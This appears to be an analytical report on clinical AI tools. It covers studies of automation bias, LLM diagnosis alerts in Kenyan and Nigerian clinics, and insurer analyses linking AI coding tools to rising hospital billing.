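Automation bias leads people to accept too many of a tool's suggestions, and alert fatigue leads them to dismiss too many, but both can develop from a sensible habit of checking a tool less once its quality seems clear. If 95% of a tool's codes are right, a coder who accepts all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the tool's errors. If only 7% of alerts are right, as in the earlier example with errors in 1% of visits, a doctor who dismisses all of them is right 93% of the time but corrects none of the misdiagnoses the tool finds.

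Doctors dismiss many ordinary alerts. *A Large Language Model Screening Tool to Target Patients* (Savage, Wang and Shieh, 2023) cites an override rate of 49% to 96% from a 2006 article on drug safety warnings. A high override rate can reflect good judgment, because many alerts do not apply to the patient. It does not measure how many useful warnings doctors dismissed.

A more accurate tool may not leave fewer errors after review if coders check its suggestions less carefully. Suppose a tool suggests 1,000 codes, of which 200 are wrong, and wary coders catch 80% of the errors, leaving 40. A better version makes only 50 errors, but coders trust it more and catch only 20% of them, which also leaves 40. These catch rates are invented, and current coding tools are well below 95% precision on difficult notes. Mismatches as frequent as Symphony's on emergency department notes should discourage coders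 from accepting suggestions blindly, but they also reduce the time a tool can save.

People can also resist a tool that is right. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This may partly explain why the physicians in the 2024 trial gained so little from a model that outscored them.

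### Showing the supporting text

People defer to software more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Showing the chart sentence each suggestion is based on ought to help, since a coder could then check a code in seconds instead of searching a long chart.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared the words that coding models highlighted with the words that professional coders had marked as evidence. The best model highlighted at least one of the coders' words in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. The study did not test whether the highlights helped anyone catch mistakes.

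Highlighting cannot reveal a condition that the tool has missed, and it may make a wrong code look better supported. If a model suggests diabetes after mistaking hemoglobin for hemoglobin A1c, as in the earlier example, the software will highlight the 8.9. A coder may find that number convincing unless they read the whole line and see the mistake.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of advice from GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong. Where the column gives a range, the rate varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

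| Form of advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

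Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. The last column provides little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the 12.2-point gain probably came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which the three versions were all correct or all wrong.

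Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list of possible diagnoses than when it was the only one given. An alert that offers several alternatives may therefore be no safer than one that names a single disease.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

A physician who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the model's. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer first, including physicians, deferred to it more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who answered first still corrected between 35% and 47% of their own errors after seeing the model's advice, though they occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis.

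This remedy also makes people defer less to good advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The model was right in most cases, so deferring to it probably helped. The better order depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious those errors are.

A physician who answers first can also influence the model. In a sample of cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the model did. A misdiagnosis alert could have the same weakness, because it reads the physician's note before judging the diagnosis. Removing the recorded diagnosis from the model's first prompt might reduce this influence.

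A misdiagnosis alert checks a diagnosis that is already in the record, so the clinician has normally made their own diagnosis before seeing the alert. But a coder who has to code the whole stay before seeing the suggestions saves no time, and saving time is a main reason for buying the tool. A hospital could still require this for a random sample of stays, which would show how much the suggestions change what coders enter.

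### Limiting the number of alerts

Savage and colleagues used a small language model to filter reminders to prescribe drugs that prevent blood clots. These drugs are dangerous for patients who are bleeding. The model processed 300 past notes and withheld 60 reminders, 48 correctly and 12 for patients who should have triggered one. It left reminders in place for 24 bleeding patients. The share of reminders that suited the patient rose from 76% to 90%. No clinician saw the reminders, so the study cannot show whether clinicians pay more attention when they receive a fifth fewer.

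Sending fewer alerts can lead to more corrected diagnoses, even if the system finds fewer errors. In the earlier example with errors in 5% of visits, the system sent 400 true alerts and 950 false ones. If doctors dismiss 96% of both kinds, they act on 16 true alerts. If a higher threshold leaves 200 true alerts and 200 false ones, and doctors dismiss only 49% of each, they act on 102 true alerts, although the system's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%. These two dismissal rates are the ends of the published range, and a real change in behavior would probably be much smaller. A hospital would have to measure the change, because if doctors kept dismissing alerts at the old rate, raising the threshold would make them act on fewer true alerts.

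### What simulated tasks can show about condition 5

An experiment with planted errors can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, which hospital records alone seldom can. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had training, an average of 12.5 minutes per case and permission to ignore the model. A hospital therefore cannot assume that physician review makes the output safe.

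These experiments do not show how large the loss would be in a hospital. Half of the cases in that trial contained a planted error, and so did 12 of the last 40 mammograms. People who see errors that often may become suspicious, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of the errors from a tool that is rarely wrong. But doctors with a real patient can repeat an examination or order a test, which they cannot do with a written case. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors.

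Most of these experiments lasted only an hour or two, but trust and fatigue build up over months. In Kaohsiung, coders used AI for 37% of summaries in the first month and 91% in the third. A single session at the start would not have shown that change. For alerts, clinicians' responses in Kenya to red alerts about their own patients are a better guide to daily use than responses to any written case.

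Simulations also leave out financial incentives. Participants in the Scandinavian trial received two cinema tickets each, whatever codes they chose, but hospital coders may be under pressure to increase revenue. None of the coding trials tested whether coders catch wrong codes that raise the payment as often as those that lower it.

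## Studies of diagnosis alerts in working clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, which together handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, rather than a physician. In 2024, Penda added AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model, to its electronic record system. Researchers have since rated notes written with the tool's help, audited its advice and run a randomized trial. In all these studies, clinicians were treating real patients and could act on the advice.

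### How AI Consult works

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a key field in the record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the drugs, the system sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red might flag an unnecessary antibiotic, for example. It opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave everything unchanged.

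*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. At first, the system checked the record only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda also had to relax the rules for red alerts because incomplete patient histories were triggering too many, though missing vital signs could still trigger one. Penda valued speed over the deeper reasoning of slower models, and after some re-engineering the answers arrived in under three seconds on average.

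### Fewer errors in the notes

Between late January and mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently, recording the colors but showing the clinicians nothing. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool, 49 without it and nearly 40,000 visits.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results for the last seven weeks, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

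| | Reduction in errors with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% | 13.9 |

These are relative reductions. The error rate without the tool follows from the first and last columns:

diagnostic errors without the tool = 1 / (18.1 × 0.160) ≈ 34.5% of visits

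With the tool, the rate was about 29%. The same calculation gives treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool.

These rates are very high. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from a diagnostic research group at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the high baseline and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reported benefit. Raters could mark down a diagnosis for being too vague or for omitting a second condition such as anemia, so their "errors" included much more than misdiagnoses. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors a year at Penda. If errors occurred in 5% of visits and the tool still prevented 16% of them, it would prevent about 3,200 a year, or one per 125 visits.

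The raters also often disagreed. When two physicians read the same visit, they agreed on whether there was a diagnostic error about 67% of the time, compared with 57% expected by chance at these error rates (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would normally make a real benefit look smaller rather than create a false one, so it does not account for the reported benefit.

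A systematic difference in the length of the notes is harder to dismiss. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the patient received the same care, and the largest improvement was in the history, the part that depends most on what the clinician writes down. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. But the physicians also found fewer wrong main diagnoses and unsuitable drugs, and longer notes alone would not easily explain that.

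The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, diagnostic errors were only 6.4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked on leaving red alerts unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also fixed slow responses in the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

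The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits, so each one prevented took roughly an hour of extra clinician time, although the tool also prevented errors in treatment and history-taking in that same hour.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor measure of the quality of care, because those who had received an unsuitable drug were less likely to do so than those who had received only suitable ones.

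Two of the patients whose cases Penda's safety team reviewed had died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The system, running silently, had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The system recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

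Penda's reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm, but they relied on 12 safety reports, which staff file only if they notice a problem. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

### What happened to harmful advice

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, so it worked more like a consultation than an alert. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records in which officers had used this version between July and September 2024.

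The physicians found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the answers (3.4%). In one, the model read "FGC", the officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also called an oxygen level of 95% abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

Harmful advice was more common than invented content. The physicians found it in 115 answers (7.8%) and considered the danger major in 37 of them. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and omitting a critical possible diagnosis. Officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

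These officers did not accept everything the model wrote. They left 62% of all notes unchanged, although the physicians considered 86% of the answers helpful. Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that officers took up harmful advice more readily than useful advice. Part of the difference may come from how the physicians counted, because about a third of the harmful answers left out an important diagnosis. If the officer had also missed that diagnosis and changed nothing, the omission would remain in the final note even though the model had not persuaded anyone.

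The tool also made some notes safer. A 25-year-old woman's only recorded diagnosis was a runny nose until the model flagged blood results that suggested iron deficiency, which the officer then added. Such changes reduced a risk in 118 records, fewer than two for every record in which an officer followed harmful advice. The counts do not reflect how serious each change was.

Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 random cases from the same version and found nothing unsafe, according to Korom and colleagues. One case had too little documentation to judge. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in the other 99 would be

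(1 − 0.078)^99 ≈ 0.0003

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, but they may also have reviewed different kinds of answers, since Agweyu and colleagues studied only the longest of the four types the tool offered. A clinic whose own staff judge its alerts could get much more favorable ratings than outside physicians would give.

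### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that measured what happened to patients after the visit. Between April and July 2025, 52 randomly chosen clinical officers used the background version of AI Consult, still running on GPT-4o, and 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics.

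The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which of the reported events counted as failures. Neither group knew which officers had the tool.

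In the audit, officers chose when to ask for advice, and the more careful ones may have asked more often. The trial's random assignment removes this problem. Korom and colleagues had also assigned the tool at random. The trial's main advance over their study was that it measured outcomes for nearly all patients, losing contact with only about 1%.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The comparison can also take the form of an odds ratio, where a value below 1 favors the tool:

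raw odds ratio = (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw result was slightly better without the tool and the adjusted result was better with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Results like these can contradict each other if the two groups saw different mixes of patients. For example, a trial might take place at two clinics, one of which treats sicker people.

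| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Treatment fails less often with the tool at each clinic but more often when the clinics' results are combined, because most patients in the tool group came from the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

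Something similar could have happened at Penda. The trial assigned officers, not patients, to the two groups, and the split of patients between the groups varied greatly from clinic to clinic. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Individual officers could also have influenced the raw totals, because the 103 officers had only 196 failures in total.

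The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to those 196 failures. The trial team reports that the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average and a typical clinic had only about 12 failures.

The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The team designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

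Earlier use of the tool may also have reduced the difference between the groups. The trial began in the same network four days after the study by Korom and colleagues ended. Some officers in the comparison group had probably been using AI Consult for weeks and may have kept good habits learned from it. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and the benefit in the earlier study had been small without coaching.

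### Better notes, but no clear gain for patients

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits and gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, and higher by similar amounts for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

When the team counted diagnoses instead of rating notes, it found little change.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
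|---|---|---|
| Adults with a new diagnosis of hypertension | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Young children with a diagnosis of malnutrition | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the malnutrition groups were small. Still, a background check should be good at finding hypertension, since the record usually includes a blood pressure reading. The officers could also copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes, which may have improved the ratings more than the care.

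Another reason for the gap is that most primary care patients recover whether or not the visit went well. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. If those rates apply to the same kind of visit, at least 94% of the errors led to no failure within two weeks, even if every failure followed an error. A tool could therefore prevent many errors with hardly any effect on the trial's main outcome.

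Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later, so a trial of this length would capture the drawbacks of an extra prescription but almost none of its benefit.

Adjusted spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, and running the model cost $0.04. This comparison excludes the cost of the record system and of the staff who maintain the tool.

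### How officers responded to red alerts

The trial's expert panel also examined 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. It rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. An alert about a missing temperature reading can be appropriate even if the diagnosis is right, so the 91.8% is not the alerts' positive predictive value for misdiagnosis.

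Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Ignoring good alerts cannot account for all of that:

716 unjustified decisions − 232 in which the officer did not follow the advice = 484

At least 484 of the unjustified decisions therefore came from officers who fully or partly followed the advice. Even if every case of full adherence was unjustified, at least 289 of these decisions involved partial adherence. The most likely explanation is that officers often acted on one part of a sound recommendation and left out the rest.

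The panel found most of GPT-4o's red-alert advice acceptable. Newer models outperform GPT-4o and would presumably give fewer unsafe answers, but a more accurate model alone may do little for patients if officers continue to use only part of its advice.

### The claim that the tool was safe

According to the trial's abstract, the assistance is safe. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". But according to the paper's discussion section, the lack of a difference between the groups "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence".

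Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could prevent most of these events or nearly double the odds of them. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

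Independent reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 serious events to the tool, so "safe" is accurate in a narrower sense. However, reviewers can find harm from bad advice more easily than harm from false reassurance. If an officer stopped looking for a diagnosis after seeing a green check mark, the record would probably look the same as for any other missed diagnosis.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

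Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and had a physician examine every patient as well. Each visit followed the same steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient and wrote a plan for tests and treatment.
2. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
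3. A physician examined the patient independently and provided the actual care.
4. The physician later compared the health worker's original and revised plans, without being told which was which.

The model's advice never affected a patient's treatment, and the model commented on every plan instead of choosing when to interrupt. Only the order in which physicians saw the two plans was random. The study therefore cannot show whether the advice helps or harms patients, but it checks the plans much better than reading notes alone would.

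The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and diagnoses for 41%, and they reported in 95% of visits that the model helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but when their time in the study ended, 10 of 18 agreed that the model had made errors. They had to explain any error they reported during a visit, which may have discouraged reporting. A clinic that relied on such reports to monitor an alert system could miss most of the problems.

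The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement in the revised plans. They found a diagnosis missing from about 43% of plans both before and after revision. The share of plans missing a drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, but tests of no clinical use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Laboratory results were also mixed. After reading the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, which was sensible in the dry season, when malaria was rare. They also added 27 anemia tests, of which one (3.7%) was positive, although about 11% of the patients the researchers screened for anemia had it. The extra tests thus found anemia less often than testing everyone with relevant symptoms would have.

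In one case, the model advised a health worker to confirm malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient had malaria, so the drug was right, but the health worker had done the opposite of what the model advised.

Academic physicians who read the notes without meeting the patients judged the revisions more favorably than the on-site physicians did. The researchers gave them 59 cases, chosen because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians saw a reduction of less than four points, which could be due to chance.

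Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for much of this disagreement. The model often prompted health workers to treat it, and the academic physicians considered these prompts more valuable than the on-site physicians did. Either group could be right, since the academics had more training, while the on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted they would keep taking the drugs.

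The disagreement weakens the evidence from Kenya, where the people who rated the notes had not met the patients either. A reviewer with only the note can check whether the diagnosis fits what the clinician wrote, but not whether the clinician overlooked a symptom. Korom and colleagues might have found a smaller improvement if a second clinician had examined each patient.

### Hospitals and richer countries

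Systems tested in hospitals and richer countries are at an earlier stage. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, which combines several language models, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The team considered the system safe to introduce, but a pilot of that length cannot rule out rare harms. Clinicians also used the system less and less as the pilot went on.

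*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* covers 550 babies in four newborn units in rural Kenya. Experts judged 75% of the system's recommendations correct and 15% partly correct. Coaching and software that worked offline helped keep use of the system high. The recommendations followed national treatment protocols, so the system had a clearer standard to meet than a system that looks for any possible misdiagnosis.

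Researchers looked back at 461 visits to an urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where an AI program assessed patients before the physician saw them. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that the program and the physician agreed in 56.8% of visits. In the others, reviewers rated the program's recommendations higher 64% of the time. Physicians did better when symptoms changed or the patient needed a physical examination. The study compared the program's recommendations with the physicians' but did not test whether an alert would have led a physician to correct a mistake.

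Other emergency department tools have a longer record. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that eight of 20 studies had tested AI in live or prospective settings, mostly at single centers. These studies included tools that detect heart attacks or identify patients to screen for hepatitis C, and several reported substantial benefits. Each such tool looks for one condition, which a laboratory test or scan can usually confirm. Their success is therefore weak evidence for a system that questions any diagnosis in the record.

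### What remains untested

The study by Korom and colleagues comes closest to testing condition 3, that alerts find enough of the serious misdiagnoses. Physicians in the study rated a random sample of visits, including those in which the tool found nothing wrong. Diagnostic errors were least common in visits whose final color for the diagnosis was green, but the physicians still found them in 20.5% of those visits, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 46.2% for red.

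The published confidence intervals also allow a rough estimate of how the errors were divided among the colors. If *p* is the error rate and *h* is half the width of its interval, the number of visits is about

n ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

For red, this gives 3.84 × 0.462 × 0.538 / 0.055², or about 316 visits.

| Final color for the diagnosis | Visits, estimated | Errors, estimated | Share of all errors |
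|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 316 | 146 | 16% |
| Yellow | 1,400 | 494 | 55% |
| Green | 1,240 | 254 | 28% |

Only about one in six of the remaining diagnostic errors had a red alert, the only kind that clinicians had to read, and more than a quarter had a green check mark. These figures understate how many errors red alerts identified, because a clinician who corrected a diagnosis after an alert would usually have ended with a yellow or green result. They also include vague and incomplete diagnoses as well as wrong ones. A system that reserved its alerts for dangerous mistakes could miss most of these errors and still meet condition 3, but the ratings do not show which errors were serious.

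Only one study has directly tested condition 4, that acting on alerts does more good than harm, and its result was inconclusive. That result may also not apply elsewhere. Penda's clinical officers have less training than physicians, so there are probably more mistakes for an alert to catch, and a smaller share of false alerts, than in an American hospital. But patients in a hospital ward are sicker, so each corrected diagnosis could matter more.

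For condition 5, that reviewers catch the tool's errors in practice, the Nigerian study offers the clearest comparison. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to sort the advice by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's plan or move it further away. On average, each patient's plan received 1.98 recommendations of the helpful kind and 1.32 of the unhelpful kind. Health workers followed 0.74 and 0.44 of them:

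helpful advice followed: 0.74 / 1.98 ≈ 37%

unhelpful advice followed: 0.44 / 1.32 ≈ 33%

The health workers were almost as likely to accept advice that moved them away from the physician's plan as advice that moved them toward it. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, so some of the "unhelpful" advice may have been good. They also knew that a physician would treat the patient, so they had less reason to be careful than a clinician whose decision is final.

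The Kenyan trial provides little evidence on this condition, because only 42 of the 1,000 red-alert outputs were unsafe or inappropriate. It also lasted less than three months, and automation bias could grow as clinicians come to trust a tool. The trial team suggests that clinicians could also lose skills by relying on it. Korom and colleagues saw signs of the opposite, since clinicians set off fewer red alerts as the weeks went by. But the clinicians may have learned only how to write notes that set off fewer alerts, and neither study tested how well they diagnosed patients without the tool.

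## What billing data show after hospitals adopted AI coding tools

Tests on past records rarely measure how a tool's mistakes affect payment, so they don't settle whether the tool meets condition 2, that coding errors do not lean towards higher payment. Insurers' claims include prices and cover millions of stays from before and after hospitals began buying AI tools. But a claim lists only the final codes. It doesn't include the notes or laboratory results, or show whether a person or a program first proposed a code.

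The most widely discussed analyses come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans, and its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. The insurers save money if hospitals code fewer severe conditions.

### Anemia codes and transfusions in maternity care

In the first analysis, published in March 2026, Wennberg and colleagues used claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They called a stay complex if its payment group required a complication or comorbidity, and left out payment groups without severity levels. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

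Maternity stays stood out, especially those with D62, the code for anemia after acute blood loss. The table compares two groups of hospitals, those where the share of maternity stays with D62 grew by at least 30% and all the others.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| D62, fast-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
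| D62, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues used transfusion as a check because it is a common treatment for this anemia and claims record it reliably. Use of the D62 code tripled at the fast-growth hospitals while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so they concluded that coding had changed more than patients' health.

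The starting rates complicate this. In 2022 the fast-growth hospitals recorded five cases of D62 for every transfusion, against about seven elsewhere, which suggests that they were undercoding anemia. By 2025 they recorded about ten, against seven and a half elsewhere. If they had only caught up with the other hospitals, the expected rate would be

1.2% × (8.2 / 1.1) ≈ 8.9%

By this rough calculation, 4.9 points of the 8.3-point rise closed the gap with the other hospitals, and the remaining 3.4 points went beyond their ratio. However, their ratio isn't necessarily the right one.

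Chance probably exaggerates the contrast as well, because the analysts chose the first group for its growth. A hospital needed only a little over 250 maternity stays to qualify. If that is the total for three years, a hospital could have about 21 stays a quarter. At a rate of 4%, roughly one of those patients would be coded D62, and one more case would double the rate. However, large hospitals dominate the averages, so chance is unlikely to explain a tripling.

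One Blue Cross insurer went further and audited patients' charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in the country. There, D62 had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer judged that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for the anemia. If the audited cases were typical of 2024, valid diagnoses made up less than 4.7% of admissions. Even if none of the 2022 codes had been valid, fewer than a quarter of the added codes could have been:

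4.7 / (23.5 − 2.9) ≈ 23%

This is the most damaging evidence in the analysis, but the insurer does not report how many charts its reviewers checked or what criteria they used, and the reviewers had no reason to be lenient. Some of the cases that failed the review may also have been coded correctly, since a physician's statement of the diagnosis is enough to support a code.

### How the analysts estimated the cost

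To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues compared what insurers paid in 2024–2025 with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. In simplified form:

added cost = stays × (complex share now − complex share before) × (payment for a complex stay − payment for a simple stay)

For example, if the share of complex stays among 100,000 rises from 37% to 40% and a complex stay costs $5,000 more, the added cost is $15 million. The formula removes the effect of general price increases, but it counts every additional complex stay as a result of coding, including stays by patients who really were sicker.

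By this method, coding accounted for about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. D62 in maternity care added an estimated $22 million. Wennberg and colleagues give that as the total for their study period, but the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, an article for the public, gives it as the cost of a single year. The article also estimates that $663 million in inpatient spending may be tied to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending may be linked to more aggressive coding. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed only inpatient claims, so their method does not support the outpatient estimate, the larger of the two.

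In a second analysis, published in September 2026, BCBSA estimated that more complex inpatient billing added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, according to Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, a Reuters report. Secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups accounted for $653 million, or about 70%. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the total is at most about $9 per member over two years. The $942 million overlaps with the earlier estimate, so the two should not be added together.

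*AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37% to 40% between early 2023 and late 2025. This seemingly small increase was behind the $942 million. Codes for some diagnoses rose much faster. Among patients having major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and codes for excess acid in the body by 33%. Anemia codes also rose, again without more transfusions.

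BCBSA argues that AI tools are good at finding such diagnoses because a single laboratory value can suggest them. That explanation fits anemia and excess acid. It fits partial blockage less well, because doctors usually diagnose that from symptoms and scans, yet partial blockage had the larger of the two reported increases. A tool that reads notes could still have found it.

### What the analysts knew about AI use

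Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI. They list press releases in which hospitals and vendors announced AI products, but do not compare the hospitals named in those releases with other hospitals.

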